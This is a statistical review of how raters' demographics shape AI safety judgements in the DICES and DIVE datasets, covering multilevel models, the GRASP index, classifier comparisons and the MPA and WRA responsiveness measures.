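Homan and colleagues analysed both sets of conversations together, with about 101,000 overall ratings from 252 raters. They used a Bayesian multilevel model from the same family as the cumulative link mixed model in the previous section. It assumes that each rating comes from a hidden score:

hidden score = conversation effect + rater's strictness + group effects + random noise

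A score below the lower threshold produces a "safe" rating, a score between the two thresholds produces "unsure", and a score above the upper threshold produces "unsafe". The model includes group effects for ethnicity, gender, age and education. For the 656 conversations with a harm grade, it also includes that grade.

The hidden score is measured in standard deviations of the noise. Homan and colleagues convert their estimates into what they call odds ratios, but that conversion is correct only for a logistic model and they use a probit model, so the figures below are in the original units. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the model is right.

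Raters differed from one another about as much as conversations did. In the version without group effects, the standard deviation was 0.85 for raters and 0.89 for conversations.

Estimating each rater's strictness is especially important for small groups. The nine Asian women in DICES-350 gave 3,150 overall ratings between them. An ordinary regression would treat these ratings as independent, so one very strict woman could make the whole group look strict. A multilevel model accounts for the ratings coming from only nine people, so its interval for the group is much wider.

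Multilevel models can also pull the estimates for small groups towards the average, as they do for raters with few ratings. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Suppose groups typically differ from the overall average by 0.3, and raters typically differ from their group's average by 0.85. A group of nine raters would keep about half of its observed difference from the overall average, and a group of 25 would keep about three-quarters. A striking result that came from a few unusual people would therefore shrink. *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality* warns that this protection depends on assumptions that are likely to fail.

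Homan and colleagues applied partial pooling only to raters and conversations. Their model barely shrinks the group effects, so a large estimate for a small intersectional group could be due to chance.

### Ethnicity, gender, age and degree of harm

The table adds up the published estimates for six groups. The percentages are for a typical rater with a college degree judging a typical conversation, averaged over age groups and degrees of harm.

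| Group | Difference from white men | Chance of rating "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0 | 16% |
| White women | +0.16 | 20% |
| East Asian men | +0.24 | 22% |
| East Asian women | −0.37 | 8% |
| South Asian men | +0.56 | 32% |
| South Asian women | +1.24 | 59% |

The low figure for East Asian women comes from an extra effect for that combination of ethnicity and gender, estimated at −0.77 (−1.50 to −0.09). The extra effect for South Asian women is estimated at 0.52, but the interval includes zero (−0.07 to 1.15), so the effect may be zero.

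Homan and colleagues conclude that ethnicity has strong effects in combination with other attributes but not by itself. The estimates don't really support the claim that ethnicity has no strong effect by itself. In a model with combinations, the coefficient for an ethnicity describes only the reference group, which here is men with a college degree. Without combinations, South Asian raters scored 1.15 higher than white raters (0.82 to 1.51) and East Asian raters scored 0.45 lower (0.08 to 0.82). Adding the combinations hardly improved the model's predictions, as Homan and colleagues acknowledge.

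The model has no term for country, although many of the raters lived in India. The South Asian effect may therefore reflect where raters live as well as their ethnicity.

Younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. Among white raters, Gen X and older raters scored 0.85 lower than Gen Z raters (−1.16 to −0.53). Among East Asian raters, there was almost no age trend. One sentence in the paper reverses the age effect, but the coefficients, plots and discussion are all consistent with the direction given here.

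Raters were more likely to answer "unsafe" when conversations were more harmful, but the size of the increase varied by group. Between benign and extreme conversations, white women's chance of answering "unsafe" rose by 11 percentage points, while Indigenous women's rose by 33, from 20% to 53%. Much of this difference arises because Indigenous women started nearer 50%, where the same change in the model's hidden score changes the percentage more. The increase in score estimated for white raters would take someone from 20% to about 39%. The rest of the difference comes from the score rising more steeply with harm for Indigenous raters (an extra trend of 0.23, 0.03 to 0.43).

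Only ten raters identified as Indigenous, so that result is fragile. The paper also reports that Indigenous raters with a high school education or less were "a staggering 3.12 times more likely" to call content unsafe. In the original units, the estimate is 1.14, with an interval from −0.23 to 2.75. It depends on splitting those ten raters by education.

### GRASP and the group association index

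A group can be stricter than others on average while its members disagree about which conversations are unsafe. *GRASP* (Group Associations in Perspectives; Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) measures whether people in a group agree with each other more than with everyone else.

In an invented example, three raters from one group and three other raters label four conversations as safe or unsafe.

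| Conversation | Group members who say "unsafe" | Others who say "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

We first measure agreement within the group using Krippendorff's alpha. Three raters give three pairs of ratings per conversation, or 12 pairs in all, and the ratings differ in two of them. To find the disagreement expected by chance, we pair the group's 12 ratings (five "unsafe" and seven "safe") regardless of conversation. The ratings differ in 35 of the 66 possible pairs. Alpha is therefore 1 − (2/12) ÷ (35/66) = 0.686.

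Cross-group agreement uses the same formula, but each pair has one rating from the group and one from the others. Of the 36 pairs on the same conversation, 11 disagree. Of all 144 pairs, regardless of conversation, 68 disagree. Cross-group agreement is therefore 1 − (11/36) ÷ (68/144) = 0.353.

The group association index divides agreement within the group by cross-group agreement, which here gives 0.686 ÷ 0.353 = 1.94. An index of 1 means group membership makes no difference to agreement. An index above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders, and an index below 1 means the reverse.

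To test whether an index could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters without changing the ratings. They recalculate the index after each shuffle and count how often a random group gets a more extreme value than the real one. Each rater's answers stay together, so the test doesn't assume that ratings are independent. But it needs enough raters. With the six in the example, there are only 20 ways to choose a group of three, so even the most extreme group would come up one time in 20.

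Testing many groups produces some false positives, so Prabhakaran and colleagues also report which results remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a stricter limit for the smaller ones. With 60 tests and an overall level of 0.05, the limit is 0.05 × 1/60 for the smallest p-value, 0.05 × 2/60 for the next, and so on. The largest p-value that meets its limit counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. The correction is meant to keep false positives to no more than about 5% of the reported findings on average.

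The table gives the results for six groups in DICES-350. Every index in it passes the uncorrected test.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Cross-group agreement | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.139 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
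| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

Only the index for white men and the cross-group agreement for Latine women remain significant after the correction. Latine women agreed with other raters more than a random group would, so their result isn't evidence of a separate point of view. The nine white men are therefore the only clear case of a group with its own perspective.

White men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", and Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the group's high agreement to this preference. But alpha already subtracts the agreement that comes from everyone favouring the same answer, so the preference can't fully explain the result.

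Which group agrees most also depends on how agreement is measured. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latine raters agreed most by Krippendorff's alpha, but White raters agreed most by two measures that don't make the same correction for chance. One of these is the share of raters who choose the most popular answer.

Prabhakaran and colleagues decide which attributes to recruit for by taking the highest index among the groups that each attribute defines. In DICES-350 the highest index is 1.262 for ethnicity combined with gender and 1.139 for ethnicity alone, so they recommend recruiting for both ethnicity and gender and giving age less priority. Chance alone tends to make the highest index larger for combinations of attributes, as it does the highest group mean, because combinations form more and smaller groups.

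They found much more in D3, a dataset in which about 4,300 raters from eight world regions judged how offensive social media comments were. Several regions and age groups had an index above 1 even after the correction. D3 differs from DICES in its task and range of countries, but it also has about 40 times as many raters, so DICES-350 may be too small to detect most group differences.

Age has a strong effect in the multilevel model and no significant effect in GRASP. These results don't necessarily conflict, because older raters can say "unsafe" less often on average without agreeing with each other about which conversations are unsafe. The GRASP analysis also leaves out DICES-990.

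The methods are more useful together for Asian women. The multilevel model estimates that East Asian women rarely call conversations unsafe, but GRASP shows that the Asian women in DICES-350 hardly agreed with each other. The average of nine people who disagree this much poorly predicts how another Asian woman would rate a conversation.

### Language models in place of raters

Because DICES records who gave each rating, researchers can also use it to check whose judgements a language model matches. Movva, Koh and Pierson did this for GPT-4 in *Annotation Alignment* (2024). *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* cites their work as evidence that language models disagree less than people do on safety tasks. If so, a panel of language models would understate how much people disagree.

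*Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no new human ratings. To build its benchmark, Demo-SafetyBench, one language model sorts prompts from DICES into 14 categories, such as hate speech and self-harm, and a second model writes extra prompts to fill out the categories. None of the original prompts fell under animal abuse, for instance, so a model wrote all 15 in the final set. The benchmark has 43,050 samples, exactly the number of conversation-rater pairs in DICES-350 (350 × 123). Naseem and colleagues attach a demographic profile to each prompt, and the samples are not all different prompts from real users.

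Three other language models then rate each prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (highest risk) after reading a profile such as "female, urban, aged 18–25, college education, Asian". GPT-4o had a reliability of 0.87 and a demographic sensitivity of 0.12. Naseem and colleagues describe this sensitivity as low and present it as a sign of robustness.

Low sensitivity could equally mean that the model isn't using the profile. If real groups disagree about a prompt, a model that represents them well should change its score when the profile changes. Checking whether it changes by the right amount would require ratings from people with those profiles, which the benchmark doesn't collect. The benchmark can therefore measure how consistent language models are, but it can't answer the question in its title about whether they reflect demographic differences.

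### What in a conversation drives a rater's decision

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* introduces Annotator Policy Models, which explain ratings using facts about the conversation, whereas multilevel models and GRASP use facts about the raters. A language model first marks which concepts are present in the conversation, such as a false claim or a chatbot that changes the subject. A simple model then learns which concepts lead a particular rater to say "unsafe". In one version, the result is a short list of rules, and the prediction is "unsafe" if any rule applies and "safe" otherwise.

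The researchers first tried the method on five language models that had labelled two other safety datasets. The simple models predicted 71–83% of these labels correctly, depending on the rater and dataset, although the abstract gives over 80%. The main text has no accuracy figure for the people who rated DICES. In a controlled test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the learned rules correctly showed the difference.

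On DICES-350, the researchers compared each person's rules with rules learned from the expert labels. They found three common reasons for a rater to say "unsafe" when the expert said "safe":

- The user had said something harmful, even though the chatbot's reply was fine.
- The chatbot had changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- The chatbot had asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

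The researchers call the first a misunderstanding of the task, since raters were supposed to judge only the reply. They treat the other two as reasonable readings of an unclear policy. All three would look the same in the multilevel model, because each would make the rater appear stricter.

The method also detected differences between groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by ice, and the chatbot replied warmly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials considered the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which college-educated raters labelled unsafe and raters with less education labelled safe. Each example is a single conversation, so it illustrates a possible difference in values but doesn't establish one.

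Most groups had rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A developer who trained a classifier on the majority vote would lose these judgements. The researchers suggest adding each group's extra rules to the majority's. Because a rule can only label a conversation unsafe, adding a group's rules makes the classifier stricter or leaves it unchanged, so a group that thinks the majority flags too much would have no influence.

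### Sincere disagreement or error

Each person rated a conversation only once, so DICES can't be used to check whether a rater would give the same answer again. The PluriHarms study, covered below, includes tests for this. In DICES, careless answers were mainly dealt with by removing unreliable raters. Aroyo and colleagues looked for people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues also list unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as a reason for suspicion. Someone with a sincere but rare view could meet that criterion, although they checked such raters by hand before removing them.

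The removals affected some groups more than others. In DICES-350, 14 of 61 men were removed but only five of 62 women, and six of 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. If frequent disagreement was one reason for removing people, the groups that lost members may appear to agree more than they really did. The researchers included all 123 raters in the Annotator Policy Models, though, so some of the unusual rules may come from people who weren't paying attention.

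Misunderstandings are harder to remove, because someone who misreads the task can still answer carefully and consistently. If one group more often judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's reply, that could look like a difference in values under every method in this section. Clearer instructions would help. Even Aroyo and colleagues describe the questions as asking whether "the conversation" contains harmful content, although raters were meant to assess only its last turn.

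The choice of conversations also limits the findings. The 1,340 in the dataset cover topics from racism to medical advice, so there are few examples of any particular harm for comparing groups. People wrote them to provoke a chatbot whose replies were often friendly and evasive, so they are weak evidence of how often raters would disagree about ordinary use, or about a chatbot that refuses plainly. The later DIVE dataset extends the study of rater diversity to AI-generated images.

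## The DIVE image ratings: who is asked changes what is flagged

DICES-350's raters included only nine white men and nine Asian women, so a few unusual people could skew a group's results. The DIVE dataset (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation) has about the same number of raters in each of its 30 groups, which are defined by gender, age and ethnicity. To build it, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images from 637 people. Raters saw each image with the prompt that produced it and scored the pair from 0 ("not at all harmful") to 4 ("completely harmful"). On average the groups' scores differed only slightly, but the choice of raters still changed the verdict on some images, mostly those involving bias.

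### Disputed images and balanced groups

The prompt-image pairs come from *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024), a public challenge to find harmless-sounding prompts that make image models produce harmful pictures. For example, the prompt "a slightly stubbed toe, nothing gory" produced a bloody image. Participants submitted pairs they considered unsafe, and five trained policy raters then judged each one.

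Rastogi and colleagues chose 450 pairs for bias, 300 for sexually explicit imagery and 250 for violence. Within each category, they prioritized pairs on which the policy raters had split, or on which most policy raters disagreed with the participant. At least one but not all of the five policy raters had voted "unsafe" on 58% of the pairs in DIVE, compared with 22% in the original collection. Most policy raters had called 24% of the pairs in DIVE unsafe, compared with 53% in the original collection. DIVE can therefore show who disagrees about disputed images, but not how common disagreement is among the images people ordinarily generate.

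The raters came from Prolific, an online research platform, and lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. The 30 groups combine two genders, five ethnicities and three age bands: Gen Z (18–27), millennials (28–43) and Gen X, which here means everyone aged 44 or over. The "East Asian" category includes people who identified as Middle Eastern, and "South Asian" includes Southeast Asians. Everyone had at least a technical or community college education. They had also opted in to studies with harmful content, which probably left out the people such images upset most.

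Each person rated about 50 pairs, for a total of 31,980 ratings, or about 32 per pair. With 30 groups, that is roughly one rating per group for each pair. DIVE can't show what Black Gen Z women think of a particular pair, because usually only one or two of them rated it. Findings about small groups come from pooling their ratings of many pairs.

Google's *Dataset Card for DIVE* (2025) lists 707 raters, of whom the researchers excluded 70. Some had skipped too many items. To find the others, the researchers looked for failed checks on harmless images, very fast work, few comments and an unusual number of "not harmful" answers, then reviewed suspicious cases by hand. They also treated formulaic matches between a rater's scores for harm to self and harm to others as a sign of low effort, so a rater who sincerely thought the images were equally harmful to both could have looked careless.

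### Harm to self and harm to others

Raters answered two questions about every pair: "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" The first answer is the rater's own opinion, while the second is a prediction about unspecified other people. Raters could answer "unsure" to either question.

| Raters | Mean harm to self | Mean harm to others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.39 |
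| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 | 0.38 |
| Latine | 0.90 | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.33 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 | 0.32 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 | 0.15 |

Averaging scores treats the steps of the scale as equal, so Rastogi and colleagues also used a measure that depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen rating by a woman is higher than a randomly chosen rating by a man, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 means that every rating by a woman is higher than every rating by a man. They compared women and men of the same age group and ethnicity, on images about the same topic, and then averaged the results.

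For harm to self, the probability was 0.55 for women over men and 0.57 for Black over White raters, the largest difference between any two ethnic groups. These differences are small. If 40% of comparisons were ties, 0.55 would mean that the woman gave the higher score 35% of the time and the man 25% of the time. By comparison, a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman about 92% of the time.

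For harm to others, the probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53. The groups therefore differed less in how they expected other people to react than in how they reacted themselves, so a developer who asks only about harm to others will see smaller group differences.

Age made almost no difference. The probability that a Gen Z rater scored higher than a Gen X rater was 0.503 for harm to self and 0.502 for harm to others. In DICES, by contrast, younger white raters were clearly more likely to call a conversation unsafe.

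Rastogi and colleagues report that even the age differences are statistically significant (p < 0.01). But their tests, as described, treat each person's 50 or so ratings as independent, an assumption that the multilevel model of DICES avoids. The sizes of the differences are therefore more informative than the p-values.

A higher average may also reflect how a group uses the scale. An earlier analysis of the same ratings, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), found that some groups used 0 and 4 more often while others preferred the scores in between. The next section describes a way to check whether a group's scores rise with severity.

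The 2024 paper also suggests why women gave higher scores. In their comments, some groups of women seemed to consider harm to other people more often. The scores don't fit this explanation well, because women's average exceeded men's by 0.23 for harm to self but by only 0.09 for harm to others.

Another possible reason is that people react more strongly to images of people like themselves. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing the 350 pairs that were sexually explicit or about gender. Women's gap between the two harm scores was 0.155 smaller than men's before the removal and 0.140 smaller after it. Removing 200 pairs about race and nationality also made almost no difference to the comparison between White and non-White raters.

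The hate speech project had found the opposite, that raters were more likely to see hate speech in comments about their own racial group. The two results may be compatible. Wang and colleagues put all non-White raters in one group, so their test can't show whether Black raters respond differently to images of Black people.

### Agreement among young Black raters

Agreement across all raters was low, at 0.24, partly because the researchers chose disputed pairs. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports higher agreement for another set of AI-generated images: 0.80 for self-harm and 0.85 for both sexual and violent content. Differences in the raters, questions and agreement measure could explain some of the gap.

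To see whether groups had their own perspectives, Rastogi and colleagues calculated the group association index, which is agreement within a group divided by the group's agreement with everyone else. They used the higher of each rater's two harm scores.

| Group | Agreement within group | Cross-group agreement | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Gen Z | 0.326 | 0.235 | 1.38 |
| Black, millennial | 0.307 | 0.237 | 1.29 |
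| Black, Gen X | 0.241 | 0.226 | 1.06 |
| Black, all ages | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| White women | 0.293 | 0.258 | 1.14 |
| White men | 0.254 | 0.249 | 1.02 |
| East Asian, Gen X | 0.189 | 0.227 | 0.83 |

Only the indices for Black raters as a whole, Black Gen Z raters and Black millennials remained significant after the correction for multiple tests. White men, the only group with a clearly separate perspective in DICES-350, had an index close to 1 in DIVE. DIVE has about 60 white men, compared with nine in DICES-350, so the earlier result may have been due to chance or specific to those conversations.

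The results for Black raters are a good reason to recruit by several attributes at once. Age had almost no effect on average scores, and no age group had an index that remained significant after the correction. But Black raters under 44 agreed with each other noticeably more than older Black raters did, and a study that recorded only ethnicity would have missed this. Even the highest within-group agreement, 0.33 among young Black raters, is low in absolute terms. They still disagreed with one another a great deal, so one of them could not represent the rest.

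### Simulating a change of raters

Most safety evaluations have only three to five ratings per item. Rastogi and colleagues simulated what would happen if all of those ratings came from one group:

1. Choose a group, such as women, and put all the other raters in a second pool.
2. For each pair, draw five ratings at random from each pool and average them. A pool flags the pair as unsafe if its average is above a threshold.
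3. Repeat this 100 times, and keep the pairs that one pool flagged and the other didn't in at least half of the runs.

Women flagged between 9 and 14 pairs in each category that men passed, and they also flagged most of the pairs that men flagged. Ethnicity mattered most for bias. As groups, South Asian, Latine and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 bias pairs that everyone else passed, or about 5–6% of the 450. White raters passed 17 bias pairs that the others flagged. South Asian raters also flagged several violent and explicit pairs that others passed, and Black raters flagged several violent ones. Gen Z raters flagged more bias than older raters, but age made little difference in the other two categories.

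A small shift in average scores can have this effect because some pairs score close to the threshold. If the threshold is 2, a pool that averages 2.1 flags an image and a pool that averages 1.9 passes it, although the two hardly disagree. The simulation counts this case the same as one where the first pool averages 3.5 and the second 0.5.

Repeating the draw 100 times also protects against chance less than it seems to. Each ethnic group gave only about six ratings per pair, so every run draws from the same few people. If those raters happen to be strict, the group will flag the pair in nearly every run, even if the group as a whole is no stricter than other groups. The problem is worse for groups that combine ethnicity and gender, which have about three ratings per pair and so can't supply five different people.

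Some of the 24 to 28 pairs would probably have appeared for any random fifth of the raters. Shuffling the demographic profiles among raters, as in the GRASP test, would show how many. The results for women are more reliable because men and women each gave about 16 ratings per pair.

### Policy raters and image classifiers

DIVE also lets researchers compare the crowd with the people and models that usually make safety decisions. The policy raters' votes were already available from the *Adversarial Nibbler* challenge. Rastogi and colleagues added two classifiers, *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) and Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which check images against a written policy.

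The majority of policy raters called 24% of the pairs unsafe, compared with 34% for LlavaGuard and 25% for ShieldGemma 2. They often flagged different pairs, and all three called only 88 of the 1,000 unsafe.

| Category | Pairs | All three said "safe" | All three said "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 307 (68%) | 16 (4%) |
| Sexually explicit | 300 | 115 (38%) | 51 (17%) |
| Violent | 250 | 87 (35%) | 21 (8%) |

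To compare the policy raters and classifiers with the crowd, the researchers gave each pair a "plurality score". They took the higher of each rater's two harm scores, and the most common of these became the pair's score. They counted a pair as unsafe if its score reached a cut-off, and they tried several cut-offs. A "false negative" was an unsafe pair that the policy raters or a classifier called safe.

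The policy raters and both classifiers had high false negative rates for bias. The policy raters and LlavaGuard had lower rates for violent and explicit images, while ShieldGemma 2 had a lower rate only for explicit ones. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that existing evaluations may miss harms that diverse raters are better at catching.

The 2024 paper reports that 25% of the images were safe according to most policy raters but unsafe according to the crowd. In DICES, by contrast, the expert was usually stricter than the crowd. The 2024 paper suggests that images may be more open to interpretation than text. The choice of pairs probably contributed too, because the researchers deliberately favoured pairs that participants called unsafe and most policy raters called safe. This makes policy raters look more lenient than they were in the original collection.

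Nor was the crowd stricter about everything. It gave a score of 0 to many of the images that policy raters considered violent.

### Problems with the term "false negative"

Calling these cases false negatives assumes that the plurality score is correct. On average, only about 15 of the roughly 32 raters gave that score. Suppose 11 raters give an image a 3, three give it a 2, eight a 1 and ten a 0. Its plurality score is 3, although most raters see little or no harm. Using the plurality score can also hide harm, as the mode did for item A in the first section.

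Using the higher of the two harm scores makes the standard for a safe image even stricter. An image can count as unsafe because raters expect other people to object, even if none of the raters object themselves. If a classifier rates such an image as safe, its only error may be that it didn't match the raters' guesses about other people.

The classifiers also had a narrower task than the crowd. The default policies of *ShieldGemma 2* cover sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content, but not stereotypes. LlavaGuard has a category for hate, humiliation and harassment, but Helff and colleagues list bias assessment as future work. A classifier that passes a stereotyped picture of a secretary may therefore be applying its policy correctly. Users can write their own policies for both models, but the ShieldGemma team fine-tuned its model only for the three default harms.

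Changing the policy can change many labels, even within a category. The ShieldGemma team relabelled part of UnsafeBench, another image dataset, under its own rules for sexual, violent and dangerous content, and far fewer images counted as unsafe.

The policy raters' decisions on bias are harder to explain by scope, because their form offered "stereotypes and bias" as a reason. In an early round of the challenge, participants gave that reason for 407 submissions, but three or more policy raters gave it for only 3 submissions. For sexually explicit imagery, the figures were 821 and 769. Quaye and colleagues suggest that what people see as a stereotype depends heavily on their background, and note that their 14 policy raters were probably less diverse than the participants. Nobody recorded the policy raters' demographics, so the effect of their background can't be separated from that of their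 training.

The gap on bias is still useful to a developer, because it shows that a filter built on these policies would let through many images that ordinary people find harmful. But counting the images a classifier misses makes sense only after the developer has decided whether the policy should cover stereotypes.

### What raters meant by "harmful"

Raters' comments show that some of their scores were about things no safety policy would cover. Wang and colleagues analysed the 5,372 comments in DIVE. About one in six ratings came with a comment, but a third of raters never commented and 14% left more than 20 comments each, so the comments mostly represent a minority who commented often.

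Many comments described feelings. Wang and colleagues counted 233 mentions of fear, nearly half of them about violent images. The second-largest group was about images that raters had labelled as not harmful, so raters could evidently find a picture frightening without thinking it unsafe.

Image quality also influenced the scores. The image models often produced distorted faces and bodies, and raters disagreed about what these meant. One rater wrote that an image was harmless because the man had "a bit of a distorted face", while another took a distorted face in a different picture as a sign of pain. If a better image model had drawn the same scenes, some of the harm scores would probably have been lower. The same classifiers, if they ignore such glitches, would then appear to have fewer false negatives.

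Some raters judged the prompt as well as the picture, despite instructions to focus on the picture. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is. Yikes". Similarly, some raters in DICES judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's reply. Two raters who agree about a picture can therefore score it differently if one of them is also judging the prompt.

Raters also seemed to rank types of harm. When an image contained both nudity and a stereotype, they often commented only on the nudity. Wang and colleagues suggest asking raters for a primary and a secondary concern, which would record both.

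The researchers used GPT-4o to detect moral language, which it found in 24% of the comments but only 7% of the prompts. Comments about care, equality or purity (a moral concern linked to disgust) tended to come with higher harm scores. The purity result is weak, however, because GPT-4o identified purity poorly in a test on Reddit posts that people had already labelled. It found only 20% of the posts labelled as being about purity, and only 31% of the posts it marked as purity had that label.

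One image shows how a group that is stricter on average can be more lenient in a particular case. The prompt contained a racial slur for Black people. Every non-Black rater called the image unsafe, and every Black rater called it safe, though only a handful of Black raters would have seen it. Raising or lowering Black raters' scores by a fixed amount would not capture their view of this image. Neither would a rule that flags whatever the group with the strictest average score flags.

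### A small model as a substitute for each group

Collecting ratings from 30 groups is expensive, so Rastogi and colleagues tested whether a language model could imitate those groups. They had a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, which is very small by current standards, score each image from 0 to 4. In one condition they gave the model no demographic information, and in another they asked it to take the perspective of a particular group, such as Asian Gen X women.

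Kendall's tau measures how far two sets of scores put items in the same order. It is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation between the model's scores and people's was 0.02 without demographic information and 0.23 with it. Adding example ratings to the prompt made no further difference on average.

Some or all of this apparently large improvement could come from explaining the rating scale, which only the demographic prompt did. It defined 0 as safe and 4 as very unsafe, while the other prompt asked for a score between 0 and 4 without defining either end. A fair comparison would include the definitions in both prompts.

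The highest achievable correlation is also well below 1. Each image has about one rating per group, so the model has to predict individual people's scores, which even a perfect estimate of the group's average would often miss.

When the prompt included demographic information, the model's scores correlated only weakly with human ratings, with average correlations of 0.22 to 0.25 for every gender, age group and ethnicity. If the model had adopted each group's perspective, a prompt describing Black Gen Z women, for example, should predict those women's ratings better than a prompt describing white Gen X men does.

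## Do higher scores mean greater severity? Responsiveness measures for rater groups

Black raters in DIVE gave higher harm scores than white raters on average, but an average doesn't show whether a group gives its highest scores to the worst images. If a group doesn't, a developer who acts on its 4s will often be acting on mild items. *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025; revised in 2026 as *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*) proposes two measures of this "responsiveness to severity". Both compare a group's scores with a set of yes/no safety votes, and which groups appear least responsive depends on who cast those votes.

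### Perceived severity and the yes/no reference

In the revised model, each rater has their own perception of how severe an item is. A crowd rater has a threshold for every score and gives the highest score whose threshold the item passes. A policy rater has a single threshold and votes "unsafe" on anything above it. The 2025 version made the stronger assumption that everyone's scores reflect one true severity. The thresholds resemble those in the graded response model, but Mishra and colleagues don't estimate them.

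Nobody can observe severity directly, so yes/no votes serve as the reference. These can be policy raters' votes, which reflect severity as the written guidelines define it. Alternatively, a developer can take the crowd's scores, leave out the group under evaluation, and count every score at or above some cut-off as an "unsafe" vote. Each vote counts separately, so if two of the five policy raters called a DIVE pair unsafe, the pair enters the calculation as two unsafe items and three safe ones.

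A responsive rater or group has scores with two properties:

- **Ordering:** as the score rises, the share of "unsafe" votes among the items with that score never falls.
- **Discrimination:** for any score, unsafe items are at least as likely as safe ones to reach it.

Here S is the score, and U = 1 means an "unsafe" vote. The first property means that the probability of an "unsafe" vote, P(U = 1 | S = s), never falls as s rises. The second means that P(S ≥ s | U = 1) is at least P(S ≥ s | U = 0) for every s. Mishra and colleagues prove that if both properties hold at each policy rater's threshold, and the group's scores are independent of those thresholds, then both also hold for the pooled votes. Including the group's own votes in a crowd reference would break this independence.

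Ordering is a stricter property than discrimination. Any set of scores that has ordering also has discrimination, but a rater can separate safe items from unsafe ones fairly well while using some middle scores in the wrong order.

### Monotonic precision area

Monotonic precision area (MPA) measures ordering. We first take all the items with a certain score and find the share of reference votes on them that are "unsafe", which is the precision at that score. We then compare this share with the highest share reached so far at each lower score:

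gain(s) = sum, over every lower score i, of [share at s − highest share among scores 0 to i]

MPA is the total of these gains divided by the largest possible total, which is 6 on a scale from 0 to 4. The table shows this calculation for two invented raters.

| Score | Rater A: share "unsafe" | Rater A: gain | Rater B: share "unsafe" | Rater B: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | – | 0.1 | – |
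| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Total | | 2.5 | | 3.4 |
| MPA (total ÷ 6) | | 0.42 | | 0.57 |

Rater A's share drops at score 3, where the gain is (0.2 − 0.1) + (0.2 − 0.3) + (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.1. An item this rater scores 3 is less likely to be unsafe than an item they score 1.

Most of both totals comes from score 4. When the shares never fall as the score rises, the total simplifies to 4 × (share at 4 − share at 0) + 2 × (share at 3 − share at 1), so the share at 2 has no effect. If rater B's shares at 1, 2 and 3 were all 0.3, those three scores would mean the same thing, yet B's MPA would fall only from 0.57 to 0.47. MPA depends mainly on how far the top of the scale differs from the bottom, although Mishra and colleagues present it as a test of how well raters convey fine gradations.

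An MPA of 1 is only possible if the shares jump from 0 to 1 in the middle of the scale. Shares that rise in even steps from 0 to 1 give 0.83. In DIVE the policy raters often disagree, which lowers the realistic maximum further. Suppose someone scored each pair by the number of policy raters who called it unsafe, with a 4 for either four or five votes. Their MPA would be 0.74, based on the vote counts that Rastogi and colleagues published.

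### Weighted recall area

Weighted recall area (WRA) measures discrimination. For each score, it multiplies the share of unsafe items that got exactly that score by the share of safe items that got a lower one, then adds up the results:

WRA = sum over s of P(S = s | U = 1) × P(S < s | U = 0)

This sum is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Suppose a rater gives three unsafe items scores of 2, 3 and 4, and three safe items scores of 0, 2 and 3. The unsafe item scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, ties in two and scores lower in one, so WRA is 6/9 = 0.67.

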